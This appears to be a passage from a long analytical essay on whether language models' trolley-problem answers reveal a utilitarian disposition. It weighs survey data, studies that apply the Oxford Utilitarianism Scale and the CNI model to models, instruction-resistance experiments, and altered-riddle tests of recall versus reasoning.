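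Part of the variation may have little to do with moral theory. Awad and colleagues compared the answers with relational mobility, a measure of how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Where mobility was higher, more people endorsed the sacrifice, with correlations of 0.67 in the switch case, 0.56 in the loop and 0.64 on the footbridge. They suggest that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, which is a bigger risk where friends are hard to replace. This explanation remains a conjecture, because the correlation is between countries and the evidence about trust comes from Western ones. If it is right, some people say "No" for social reasons, and a "Yes" may show only that these reasons are weaker where they live.

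The footbridge figure is also higher than older results. About three quarters of the people who completed the site's optional survey were men, and a similar share were under 32. Research that Awad and colleagues cite found that acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen in recent decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990.

### What philosophers answer

Philosophers are a useful comparison because researchers can ask them which moral theory they accept. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, invited 7,685 professional philosophers to take a survey in 2020, and 1,785 completed it. In the *Trolley problem* results, 63.4% accepted or leaned towards switching and 13.3% towards not switching. The *Footbridge* results are almost the reverse, with 22.0% for pushing and 56.0% against.

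In the same survey, 30.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, or 21.4% if those who also accepted a rival theory are excluded. 1,101 philosophers would switch, and 532 accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. Even if all 532 would switch, at least 569 of the 1,101 (52%) did not favour consequentialism. Since utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, at least the same share of switchers are not utilitarians.

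Among the philosophers whose answers to both trolley questions PhilPapers could compare, 1,060 favoured switching, and about two thirds of them (690) did not favour pushing. Those 690 were part of a group of 1,024 who did not favour pushing, which seems to include the undecided. Nearly all of those who favoured pushing (370 of 377) also favoured switching.

Many philosophers chose neither answer. On the switch question, 7.7% were undecided, 6.2% thought there was no fact of the matter, and 5.1% found the question too unclear. The survey asked what one *ought* to do, but the word "permissible" appears nine times in the 63 alternative answers PhilPapers received. Those who used it apparently wanted to say that switching is allowed but not required.

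The order of the questions affected even these professionals' answers. Among those who chose one of the two main answers, 89% favoured switching in one order and 78% in the other. The change came almost entirely from people who would not push. A poll with only the switch question doesn't prompt respondents to compare the switch with the bridge.

### How much one answer is worth

Odds make it easier to compare the evidence from different answers. A 25% chance that somebody is a utilitarian is the same as odds of 1 to 3. The odds after an answer are the previous odds multiplied by the share of utilitarians who would give that answer, divided by the share of non-utilitarians who would.

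Suppose again that every utilitarian diverts the trolley and that 80% of everyone else does. A "Yes" at the switch then multiplies the odds that the respondent is a utilitarian by 1/0.8, or 1.25. The odds rise from 1:3 to 1.25:3, which raises the probability from 25% to about 29%.

The footbridge case distinguishes utilitarians from other people better than the switch case does. If a quarter of people are utilitarians and all of them push, 35% of the rest must also push to produce the 51% in the Moral Machine data. A utilitarian is then 1 divided by 0.35, or about 2.9, times as likely to push as someone who is not. Learning that a person would push therefore raises the estimated probability that they are a utilitarian from 25% to about 49%.

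The philosophers' answers provide a rough check on these invented figures. One comparison on each PhilPapers page seems to be between philosophers who accept consequentialism and the rest, judging by the group sizes and the direction of the correlations. If so, 437 of 491 consequentialists would switch, compared with 536 of 799 others, and 230 of 482 consequentialists would push, compared with 115 of 845 others.

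| Answer | Utilitarians or consequentialists | Everyone else | Odds multiply by | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert, invented figures | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 29% |
| Divert, philosophers | 89% | 67% | 1.3 | 31% |
| Push, invented figures | 100% | 35% | 2.9 | 49% |
| Push, philosophers | 48% | 14% | 3.5 | 54% |

If fewer than half of consequentialists favour pushing, as the philosophers' figures suggest, a "No" in the footbridge test is far from proof that someone rejects consequentialism. It would lower an estimated 25% chance that the person is a consequentialist only to about 17%. Some consequentialists may be undecided, and others may think that people do more good in the long run by following a rule against pushing strangers off bridges.

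Multiplying the two factors for somebody who both diverts and pushes would also be a mistake, because the two answers are not independent. Of the philosophers who push, 98% also divert, so learning that a person diverts adds almost nothing once we know that they push.

For language models, a multiplier of 1.25 may be too high, because the 80% comes from people and nobody knows how often a model without a utilitarian disposition would divert. If 98% of such models did, the multiplier would be 1.02, and the estimate would rise from 25% to just over 25%. So the unanimity of Opper's polls does not help premise 2. It could mean that all the models are utilitarian, or that almost any chatbot diverts whatever its moral outlook. When Himmelreich described the scene, GPT-4o always diverted the trolley and never pushed the man, as double effect and the redirection principle recommend.

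### Three open models in all three cases

Hatemo and colleagues gave the switch, loop and footbridge cases to three small models that anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral's Ministral 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. They told each model to take on the identity of a person of a given age, nationality and gender, "with all the typical stereotypes of this persona". They used 852 personas, covering every combination of 71 ages, six nationalities and two genders. Native speakers translated the prompts into other languages. Another language model classified each reply by whether it sacrificed the one person.

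The next table gives the percentage who sacrificed the one person. Each figure is a simple average of the rates for the six nationalities, and the column for people comes from the Moral Machine data.

| Case | People | Llama | Ministral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 86 | 89 | 85 | 47 |
| Loop | 78 | 84 | 89 | 78 |
| Footbridge | 48 | 55 | 67 | 36 |

All three models were more willing to divert the trolley in the loop case than to push the man. Llama's averages rank the cases in the same order as those of the human respondents, who were visitors to a website, and stay within seven points of them. By this measure, Llama is about as utilitarian as those respondents.

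Qwen's answers are stranger, and it is hard to see any moral position behind them. It diverted far more often in the loop than at the switch, and Ministral slightly more often. No view in the table of theories permits killing the man on the loop but forbids killing the man on an ordinary side track, and human respondents in every country diverted more often at the switch. Qwen's rate at the switch also ranged from 80% for American personas to 20% for French ones, though the French people in the dataset were the most willing of the six nationalities to divert.

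The personas are one likely cause. A model playing a stereotyped Frenchman of 70 isn't giving its own default answer, so these results don't contradict the near-unanimity in Opper's polls. The translations may also have contributed, as may errors in sorting the replies, which the researchers acknowledge. The paper's sample French prompt for the switch case describes the footbridge case instead. This may be only a mistake in the write-up, but if the experiment contained the same mistake, it would help explain the low French figures.

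Like many researchers, Hatemo and colleagues call intervening "the Utilitarian path". They invited the models to explain their decisions but did not analyse the explanations, so they could not tell whether a persona intervened to maximise well-being or because it thought the harm was an excusable side effect.

### The reply from stated reasons

Someone who accepts all this can still defend the inference by pointing to the models' explanations. People with many different moral views may divert the trolley, but 42 of the 50 replies in Opper's largest poll cited utilitarianism or consequentialism. The defender would therefore change premise 2 to say that only a utilitarian would divert *for utilitarian reasons*.

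Asking for explanations is a real improvement, because models that give the same verdict can explain it differently, as GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did. But the most common reason, that fewer people die, appeared in all 50 replies and doesn't distinguish utilitarians from non-utilitarians. Double effect requires the good to outweigh the harm, a threshold view counts the lives at stake, and the redirection principle would give a bystander no reason to turn the trolley onto a larger group.

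The word "utilitarian" is more specific, but psychologists and journalists have described pulling the lever as utilitarian for so long that a respondent might use the word for any decision to pull. Its value as evidence depends on how often non-utilitarians would use it. Suppose that 95% of utilitarian models would use the word. If 20% of other models would too, its use multiplies the odds that a model is utilitarian by 4.75, which raises a 25% estimate to 61%. If 80% of the others would, the estimate rises only to 28%. Nobody has measured how often non-utilitarian models use the word, but prompting for an ethical framework, as Opper did, probably raises the rate.

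Comparing a model's stated reason with its other answers is a better check. If saving the most lives is enough to justify killing the man on the side track, it is also enough to justify pushing the man off the bridge. Most of the models in Singh and colleagues' study usually declined to push him. Even if such a model cites utilitarianism at the switch, something else is also affecting its verdicts.

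## What a utilitarian disposition would look like

Premise 3 is that a model's answer to the switch case reflects a tendency that also shows in other cases. The footbridge answers count against this, as does the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found in other dilemmas. But a tendency can have exceptions, so whether the premise holds depends on which exceptions are compatible with a utilitarian disposition.

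### A pattern across cases

A utilitarian disposition consists of what a person or model would choose in many cases, most of which nobody has tried. Sugar is similarly soluble even while it is dry, because it would dissolve in water. A lump that stays solid in a cup already saturated with sugar doesn't show that sugar is insoluble. One answer is a small sample of a person's or model's pattern of choices and may fit that pattern by accident.

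A utilitarian's choice depends on the outcome, and changes if the outcome changes enough. A utilitarian who diverts the trolley from five people onto one will not divert it from one onto five. The choice should stay the same if the outcome does, because it makes no basic difference whether the one death is a means or a side effect, whether saving the five requires pulling a lever or leaving it alone, or whether the one person is a stranger or the agent's own child.

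A test that varies only the number of people on each track is too easy, because a crude rule such as "send the trolley towards fewer people" would get every answer right. The test also needs cases about other things, such as lies, money and medical care, because a utilitarian would decide those by their outcomes too.

Regular departures from the pattern count against a utilitarian disposition. For example, a model might consistently endorse diverting the trolley but not pushing the man, across many wordings of the question. Other departures count less against it. A utilitarian surgeon might refuse to kill a healthy patient whose organs would save five others, because people who feared surgeons would avoid hospitals. Even if the question specifies that nobody will ever find out, respondents may not believe it.

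Models that agree on one version of the trolley problem can disagree when the details change. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, a session with four models, the choice was apparently between three nuns and a homeless woman pregnant with twins. Gemini 3.1 Pro voted not to throw the switch, and it described Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 as arguing for throwing it. Gemini counted the twins, which made three lives on each side. A utilitarian who counted the same way could also leave the switch alone, so the models may have disagreed about who counts rather than about moral theory. However, Gemini also refused to weigh people by their "perceived societal contribution", whereas a utilitarian would want to know how much good each survivor would do for others.

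### The two halves of utilitarianism

Psychologists had trouble with the same inference about people. Several studies found that people who approve of the sacrifice in trolley-type dilemmas tend to score higher on measures of psychopathy, which involves a lack of concern for others. This would be surprising if approving of the sacrifice were a sign of caring about everybody's good.

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, explain the finding by separating two ways utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality. It permits any harm to innocent people that produces a better outcome, which they call instrumental harm. It also requires us to give everyone's well-being equal weight, however distant they are and whatever we must give up, which they call impartial beneficence. Trolley dilemmas test almost only the willingness to harm. A psychopath might push a man off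 a footbridge but would be unlikely to give away income to help strangers abroad.

Impartial beneficence demands a great deal. Kahane and colleagues note that the median British donation to charity was £168 a year, when the median salary was about £27,000. Many members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of helping others, pledge at least 10% of their income. Ten percent of that salary is £2,700, or 16 times the median donation, and strict utilitarianism arguably requires considerably more. Impartiality also differs from heroism, since someone may risk their life for a drowning child and still see no reason to give up an affluent lifestyle. The models that turned the trolley onto themselves in Opper's small poll gave an answer consistent with either impartiality or heroism.

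The researchers built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure the two halves separately. People rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five concern impartial beneficence, such as the claim that it is wrong to keep money you don't need when you could donate it effectively. Four concern instrumental harm, such as the claim that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall.

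In the general population, scores for impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were independent. People with more empathic concern scored higher on the first and lower on the second. Among moral philosophers the two scores were closely associated, presumably because many philosophers accept or reject utilitarianism as a whole. Kahane, Everett and colleagues write in *The Disunity of Utilitarian Psychology*, a blog post about the scale, that Peter Singer, the best-known living utilitarian, scored "predictably highly".

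A language model learns from text by philosophers and by everybody else, so it could resemble either group in whether willingness to divert the trolley goes together with impartial concern for everyone. Until someone shows that the two go together in models, a model's willingness to divert the trolley is not evidence of impartial concern.

Kahane and colleagues advise against asking respondents which theory they accept, because people often don't know which principles their own judgments follow. Research they cite found that people who endorse utilitarian principles in the abstract do not tend to reject the opposing ones. They recommend looking at a wide range of judgments instead. The same caution applies to the 42 replies in Opper's poll of 50 that cited utilitarianism or consequentialism. It also applies to some extent to the Oxford scale, since most of its statements are fairly general.

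### The Oxford scale applied to models

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2024) gave the scale to 15 models in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*. They wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the order of the options reversed, and ran each statement ten times with each version, for 540 answers per model. Averaging over normal and reversed versions cancels any tendency to pick high numbers. They discarded five of the 30 average scores because the answers behind them varied too much, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on the same statement.

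The table gives average scores for a few of the models and for the 282 members of the public in the original research. The midpoint of the scale is 4.

| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

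A utilitarian should score high on both instrumental harm and impartial beneficence. Of the 11 models with a usable score for instrumental harm, nine scored significantly lower than the public and only one, the small model Yi-6b, scored significantly higher. For impartial beneficence, ten of 14 models scored significantly higher than the public. Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly reject instrumental harm and strongly endorse impartial beneficence, a combination that matches neither the public nor any of the moral theories they compared.

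The strong endorsement of impartial beneficence came mostly from small models. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, among the most capable models in the test, all scored below 4 in both columns, so on average they disagreed with both halves of utilitarianism. The researchers also observed that larger models accepted impartial beneficence less.

A repeat of the test on nine of the models used 90 new statements, written by GPT-4 and checked by three experts on utilitarianism, and gave similar averages. The results are therefore less likely to depend on the wording of the original nine statements. But the significance tests seem to count hundreds of repeated answers to a few statements as separate evidence, so they look more conclusive than they are. All the models have since been superseded. Low scores on instrumental harm could also come from training models not to endorse violence. A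 model might avoid agreeing that innocent people must sometimes die and still choose the option with fewer deaths in a particular case.

### Separating outcomes, norms and inaction

The usual dilemmas also don't show why someone gives a particular answer. In the switch case, the choice with the better outcome requires acting and breaks a norm against killing. Someone who says "Yes" may care about the outcome, or may care little about the norm and simply be inclined to act. To separate these explanations, the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues developed the CNI model, which estimates three quantities between 0 and 1: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

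The CNI model treats an answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the outcome settles the choice. If it doesn't, a norm settles the choice with probability N. If neither does, the respondent does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

There are two routes to diverting the trolley in the switch case. The outcome may settle the choice, with probability C. Or neither the outcome nor the norm settles it, with probability (1 − C)(1 − N), and the respondent acts anyway. Adding the two gives the total:

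P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

If C is 1, the second term disappears and the respondent diverts 100% of the time. If N and I are both 0, the formula becomes C + (1 − C), which is also 100%, whatever the value of C. A respondent who always diverts the trolley could therefore have C at 1, or could have all three parameters at 0, ignoring outcomes and acting whenever there is something to do.

Gawronski and colleagues therefore use four versions of each dilemma. Acting leads to the better outcome in two versions and the worse outcome in the other two. Within each pair, a norm forbids acting in one version and requires it in the other. In the trolley versions below, which are only an illustration, a norm requires acting when the respondent can stop somebody else who is about to kill. The table shows how often four imaginary respondents would act. The mixed respondent has C = 0.6, N = 0.5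 and I = 0.5.

| Possible action | Outcome-driven (C = 1) | Always acts (C = N = I = 0) | Norm-driven (C = 0, N = 1) | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley from five onto one | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Turn the trolley from one onto five | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Stop somebody turning it from one onto five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Stop somebody turning it from five onto one | 0% | 100% | 100% | 30% |

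Each column is different, and C, N and I can be calculated from the rates. The mixed respondent turns the trolley 60 percentage points more often when doing so saves lives than when it costs them (70% minus 10%), so C is 0.6. When acting leads to the better outcome, the respondent acts 20 points more often if a norm requires it (90% minus 70%). That difference equals (1 − C) × N, or 0.4 × N, so N is 0.5. In the 10% of cases where the respondent turns the trolley onto five people, the reason must be neither consequences nor norms. That rate equals 0.4 × 0.5 × (1 − I), so I is also 0.5.

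Two of the four versions would not be enough to measure C, N and I. Suppose a respondent chooses half the time to turn the trolley away from five people and onto one, and half the time to stop somebody else from doing so. These rates fit a person who is guided equally by outcomes and by norms (C = 0.5, N = 1). They also fit one who ignores both and tosses a coin (C = N = 0, I = 0.5). Lee and colleagues' pair about the injured deer has this structure. Pairs like that can still reveal a strong preference for inaction. Testing a language model on all four versions would require only a set of such dilemmas and many repeated runs.

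The model depends on researchers being right about which choice a norm favours. Someone who believes, as Thomson did in 1985, that turning the trolley violates nobody's rights could have strong respect for norms and still divert every time. The model also puts the footbridge and switch cases in the same category, because acting saves lives and breaks a norm in both. GPT-4o always diverts in the described switch case and never pushes, so an average of its answers would describe neither case. C reflects how strongly outcomes influence a respondent's choices, and a respondent who is strongly influenced by outcomes can still care more about some people than others.

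### Reasons before and after a decision

A model's reasons might help clarify its disposition when its choices leave it uncertain. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* examines the reasons models gave in 640 dilemmas about a driverless car with failed brakes, none of which is a switch case. The groups in the dilemmas had one to five members and varied in age, gender, social status and fitness. The prompt told the models to reason before choosing in half of the tests and to explain after choosing in the other half. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight counted as consequentialist, such as the number of lives or a person's future contribution, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone equally or obeying the law.

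On average, about 62% of the reasons models gave after a decision were consequentialist, compared with about 53% of those they gave before one. The paper describes the earlier reasoning as mostly deontological, which is true of many of the models but not of the average. The two sets of reasons came from separate runs, so they don't show that any model reasoned one way and then explained the same decision another way.

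Reasoning first also led the models to save the larger group more often. On a scale from 0 (always saving the individual) to 1 (always saving the group), they averaged 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first. So when the models reasoned first, they made more of the choices a utilitarian would make but cited fewer consequentialist reasons.

The study's classification of reasons may explain this. It classifies "Egalitarianism", which treats every life as equally valuable, as deontological, but utilitarians hold that view too. Jeremy Bentham, who founded utilitarianism, wanted each person to count for one and nobody for more than one. Models that cited egalitarianism more often also tended to save more people. The study classifies "Save the Strong" as consequentialist, though a utilitarian has no basic preference for athletes. Counting these reasons is therefore a poor way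 to measure utilitarianism.

Reasons given before a choice were more closely related to it than reasons given afterwards. The researchers suggest that explanations given afterwards may be offered because they are expected. If the models in Opper's polls voted before explaining their votes, their frequent mentions of utilitarianism deserve less weight.

### Knowing a theory and acting on it

A model can also be good at utilitarian reasoning without being utilitarian. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests the quality of moral reasoning with 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. One criterion might require a model to notice a particular person's interests, and another to justify a trade-off. The score is meant not to depend on the model's conclusion. As a check, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios, and the two sets received similar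 average scores, 0.53 and 0.55.

In a separate set of 150 scenarios, models had to reason under one of five theories. They scored highest under Kant's duty-based ethics (65.9%) and Bentham's utilitarianism (64.8%), compared with 58.0% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% for a theory that derives morality from agreements between self-interested people. These gaps are differences in skill, though *MOREBENCH* calls them partiality towards certain theories. A law student who argues both sides of a case equally well hasn't shown a preference for either. Likewise, the models scored almost equally under Kant's and Bentham's theories, which give opposite advice in many cases.

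Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench is closer to a test of behaviour. It gives models 100 everyday scenarios in which a duty conflicts with a better outcome, according to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor wants to bypass the protocol to enrol a child in a cancer study. Three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, classify each response by majority vote as more consequentialist or more deontological.

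Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would have violated a deontological principle, and recent Claude models were the most duty-based of those tested. They differed from the others most sharply over honesty, often declining a task rather than being dishonest. xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist, and carried out many requests that other models refused. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20, apparently the same as Grok 4.2, both voted "Yes" to diverting the trolley in Opper's poll of 50.

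This is a problem for premise 3. An answer that every model gives can't predict how the models differ, and here the differences are large. Someone who knew only the trolley votes would have expected Claude and Grok to treat the sales executive the same way.

Grok's position in the ranking doesn't make it a utilitarian. The Decoder reports that it does almost anything users ask, with little moral reflection, whereas a utilitarian assistant would refuse to hand over the customer data if this would do more harm than good. An obedient assistant and a utilitarian one would both comply when breaking a rule serves a good purpose. Requests that break a rule and also make things worse would distinguish them. The CNI model makes this distinction by including actions with the worse outcome. The scoring is also open to question, because Claude Opus 4.7 is both one of the models tested and one of the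 three judges.

A smaller study, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), also found that models' answers vary with the case. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet alternated between utilitarian and deontological choices across 12 scenarios that 1,675 Persian–English bilinguals had answered in earlier research. In one scenario, a hospital director must decide whether to take his own son off a ventilator to save five patients, which tests impartiality as well as willingness to harm. Others, such as keeping the money from a lost wallet or lying on a résumé, are less useful for detecting a utilitarian, who could easily object to both because one person's gain may be smaller than the harm to someone else.

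### Whether a disposition should resist instruction

A model that gives duty-based answers when told to may still have a utilitarian disposition, as with Ding and colleagues' framings. But companies that build products on a model usually add standing instructions. If one sentence could remove the disposition, knowing about it would not help users much to predict how those products behave. Resistance to instruction therefore measures both how strong a disposition is and how widely it would show.

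Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, measured it in three outdated OpenAI models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini. They collected 65,575 answers to 41 trolley problems and similar dilemmas under four conditions. In one condition, they gave the model no moral guidance. In the others, they told it to treat human dignity as absolute and never weigh lives against each other, to balance dignity against the number of lives, or to save as many lives as possible. GPT-3.5 often refused to decide. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4 and o3-mini sacrificed the smaller group.

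| Model and cases | No guidance | Absolute dignity | Balancing | Most lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all 41 cases | 79 | 70 | 89 | 87 |
| GPT-4, switch | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4, footbridge | 6 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| GPT-4, organ transplant | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| o3-mini, all 41 cases | 76 | 13 | 73 | 82 |

Resistance to instructions isn't enough to show a utilitarian disposition. In the switch case, GPT-4 diverted the trolley every time, even when the instruction specified that the number of lives was irrelevant, but the same instructions moved its footbridge answers from 0% to 100%. It also pushed the man more often when told to balance dignity against lives than when told simply to save the most lives, which makes no sense on any moral theory. Utilitarianism therefore doesn't explain GPT-4's fixed answer to the switch case.

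GPT-4's most surprising answers were to the organ transplant case, in which a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use her organs to save five others. GPT-4 nearly always endorsed killing the patient, although without guidance it hardly ever endorsed pushing the man off the footbridge. The wording may explain this. Engel and colleagues added a sentence to the dilemmas that had no trolley, to make the choice clear, and they give the example "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients". If the transplant case ended that way, GPT-4 may have answered it as another question about a lever.

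The reasoning model o3-mini followed the instruction about dignity much more closely. It never diverted the trolley under that instruction, and its overall rate fell from 76% to 13%. Without guidance, it declined the transplant 72% of the time, but it always endorsed the transplant when told to save as many lives as possible. Its answers hardly changed when it was told to balance the two concerns. These answers could come from a utilitarian tendency that gives way to clear instructions, or from a model that follows instructions and tends to save the larger number when it has none.

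Philosophy Bench also tested how newer models respond to system prompts that favour one moral theory, by telling them either to respect duties or to pursue good outcomes. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its behaviour most. It also refused more often under either kind of instruction, and a refusal doesn't show that a model has adopted the theory in its prompt. Across all the model families, instructions to respect duties had a stronger effect than instructions to pursue good outcomes. A strong utilitarian disposition would have produced the opposite result, because the instructions about duties would have had to overcome it. Those instructions may have had the stronger effect because they reinforce the training developers have already given the models to refuse harmful requests.

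*Do No Harm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to change models' answers without using instructions. The researchers found patterns of internal activity in two of Meta's models that they associated with concepts such as fairness and empathy. They strengthened or weakened these patterns while the models answered items from the Oxford scale and the Greatest Good Benchmark. The newer model, Llama 3.3, was harder to shift than Llama 3.1 and more confident in its answers. Its answers may therefore be more settled, though a model's answers can be just as settled against utilitarianism.

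### Do some models lean utilitarian?

Few people are utilitarians in every respect, and Kahane and colleagues treat utilitarian tendencies as a matter of degree. A model could likewise lean towards utilitarianism without meeting the strict definition, and there is some evidence that a few models do.

GPT-4 and o3-mini sacrificed the smaller number in 79% and 76% of their unguided answers to Engel's dilemmas, compared with 52% for people. The driverless-car study compared six reasoning models with their closest non-reasoning counterparts. All six saved the larger group more often, and five gave a greater share of consequentialist reasons. A small Llama model changed most, with its score for saving the group rising from 0.58 to 0.87. Training on people's preferences between replies also raised this score in all four models that had a suitable earlier version for comparison, although three of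 them then gave more deontological reasons.

The gap between the models and people in Engel's data is hard to dismiss, but its meaning is less clear. Engel and colleagues describe the models as more interventionist "and thus more utilitarian", but a respondent with N and I at 0 would also be interventionist, even without caring about outcomes. The driverless-car results are better evidence, because saving either group sometimes requires action and sometimes doesn't. They suggest that reasoning models more consistently favor saving the larger number when somebody has to die. That preference is one part of a utilitarian disposition, but a person who would never harm somebody as a means could share it.

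A model's answers on one kind of moral test may be a poor guide to its answers on another. In the Greatest Good Benchmark, GPT-4 clearly disagreed with instrumental harm, averaging 2.04 out of 7, yet it chose to sacrifice people in most of Engel's dilemmas. The two groups may have used different versions of GPT-4, but Kahane and colleagues warn about this same contrast between the principles people endorse and the choices they make in particular cases.

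o3-mini is the best candidate for a utilitarian lean. It diverted the trolley under every neutral wording, often pushed the man when the scene was clear, and usually saved the larger number across many dilemmas. But it declined to operate in most of the unguided transplant cases, and its footbridge verdict changed greatly with the wording. None of these tests measured its impartial beneficence, which Kahane and colleagues consider the core of utilitarianism.

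Even convincing evidence that o3-mini has a utilitarian disposition would not show that current models in general do. GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the man in Himmelreich's tests. Claude Opus 4.7 diverts the trolley but refuses three quarters of the requests that would break a duty. The switch case is one of the few where models like these give answers that look utilitarian.

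## Whether the answer is reasoned or recalled

Models look much more utilitarian in the switch case than in most other cases, and a simple explanation is that the answer was in their training data. This explanation conflicts with Premise 4, which states that a model's answer comes from weighing the details of the case, not from recalling the answer to a familiar question.

### Recall and learned reasoning

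Everything a language model does depends on its training, so an answer isn't recalled merely because it came from text. A pupil who memorised that 12 × 12 is 144 and a pupil who learned to multiply both owe their answer to school, but only the second can work out 12 × 13. What a model learned from text still counts as reasoning for premise 4, provided that its answer would change in the right way if the details of the case changed.

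An answer to a familiar question isn't necessarily recalled in this sense either. Most of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey had presumably decided about the switch years earlier, yet any of them would change their answer if told that the five people had already left the track.

Models are more likely to recall an answer to the switch case than to almost any other moral question, because it is among the most discussed examples in ethics. People who retell it usually add that most of us would divert the trolley, and often that this is the utilitarian choice. A model could therefore recall the verdict, the argument and the utilitarian label together. Describing the scene instead of naming the problem, as Himmelreich did, does little to prevent this, because the description is just as recognisable as the name.

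Comparing a model's answers to the switch and footbridge cases doesn't help much either, because the usual verdict on the footbridge is almost as famous as the one on the switch. A model such as GPT-4o, which diverts the trolley but won't push the man, might be applying a moral distinction or recalling two answers.

### Changing a detail that should reverse the answer

Changing the trolley problem can show whether a model is reasoning or recalling only if the change reverses the right answer. Suppose the five people on the main track are already dead and the one on the side track is alive. Pulling the lever would kill one person without saving anyone, so utilitarians and their opponents would agree not to pull it. A model that pulls it has answered the familiar question instead. Emptying the side track in the original problem would not work as a test, because a model should then pull the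 lever whether it was reasoning or recalling.

Versions of the trolley problem with dead people on the track already circulate online, but the most careful experiments of this kind use riddles and logic puzzles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, simply because three days have passed.

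Nine models solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered versions. The 100 people in the study did better on the altered versions, solving 80.5% of them compared with 50.5% of the originals. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from treating the riddle as if it still had a trick.

The researchers also tested directly for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The more closely a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Interference from memory would produce that pattern, unlike general carelessness.

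The comparison with people is less reliable. Each participant saw three riddles of each kind, so they could notice that some had no trick, whereas the models answered every question separately. The models also had to answer without extended reasoning. Three of them, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave identical votes in Opper's poll of five lives against four. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops between original and altered riddles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest. Models that give the same trolley answers can therefore differ considerably in how much familiar wording misleads them.

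One could defend the models by arguing that questions that look like riddles nearly always contain a trick, so it is reasonable to expect one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that their conclusion stands because the models still failed to check whether the question needed a trick. Their reply also applies to trolley problems. It is usually safe to assume that five people on a track are alive, but a model that relies on that assumption isn't weighing the details of the case.

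### Why a failure or a pass can mislead

A model might also fail an altered puzzle because it can't solve the new version. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) checked for this by making small edits to 97 well-known logic puzzles that left each with an obvious answer. For 64 of them, they added a third version with the same logic as the easy one but a different setting. One puzzle about chameleons that change colour when they meet became a puzzle about football fans who change teams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on those 64 puzzles for six of the models.

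| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models in this part of the study did better in the new setting than on the easy version that resembled the famous puzzle. GPT-4o could evidently handle the logic of many problems it got wrong when the wording was familiar. For o3, the evidence of recall is weak, since its gain of five points amounts to about three of the 64 puzzles. Newer models have replaced all of these, and o3's better results suggest that the problem may shrink. But two of the models Malek and colleagues tested, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also drafted the puzzles in new settings and may have worded them more clearly than the originals.

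Models sometimes fail even after identifying how a puzzle has been changed. In the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle, a breeding pair's descendants multiply according to the Fibonacci sequence. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number should never change. A reasoning model identified this but rejected the literal meaning as trivial and treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile, which brought back the Fibonacci sequence.

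A model might suppose that someone who typed "five dead people" had garbled the usual trolley problem, and answer the question it thought they meant. That would be a mistake about the user's intentions, not about ethics. Asking the model to state who is alive on each track before it answers would help to distinguish the two kinds of mistake. The format of a test can also lower scores. RIET Lab, a research group, tested how well twelve leading models apply moral principles and concluded that much of the models' poor performance came from the output format and the way the lab had framed the task.

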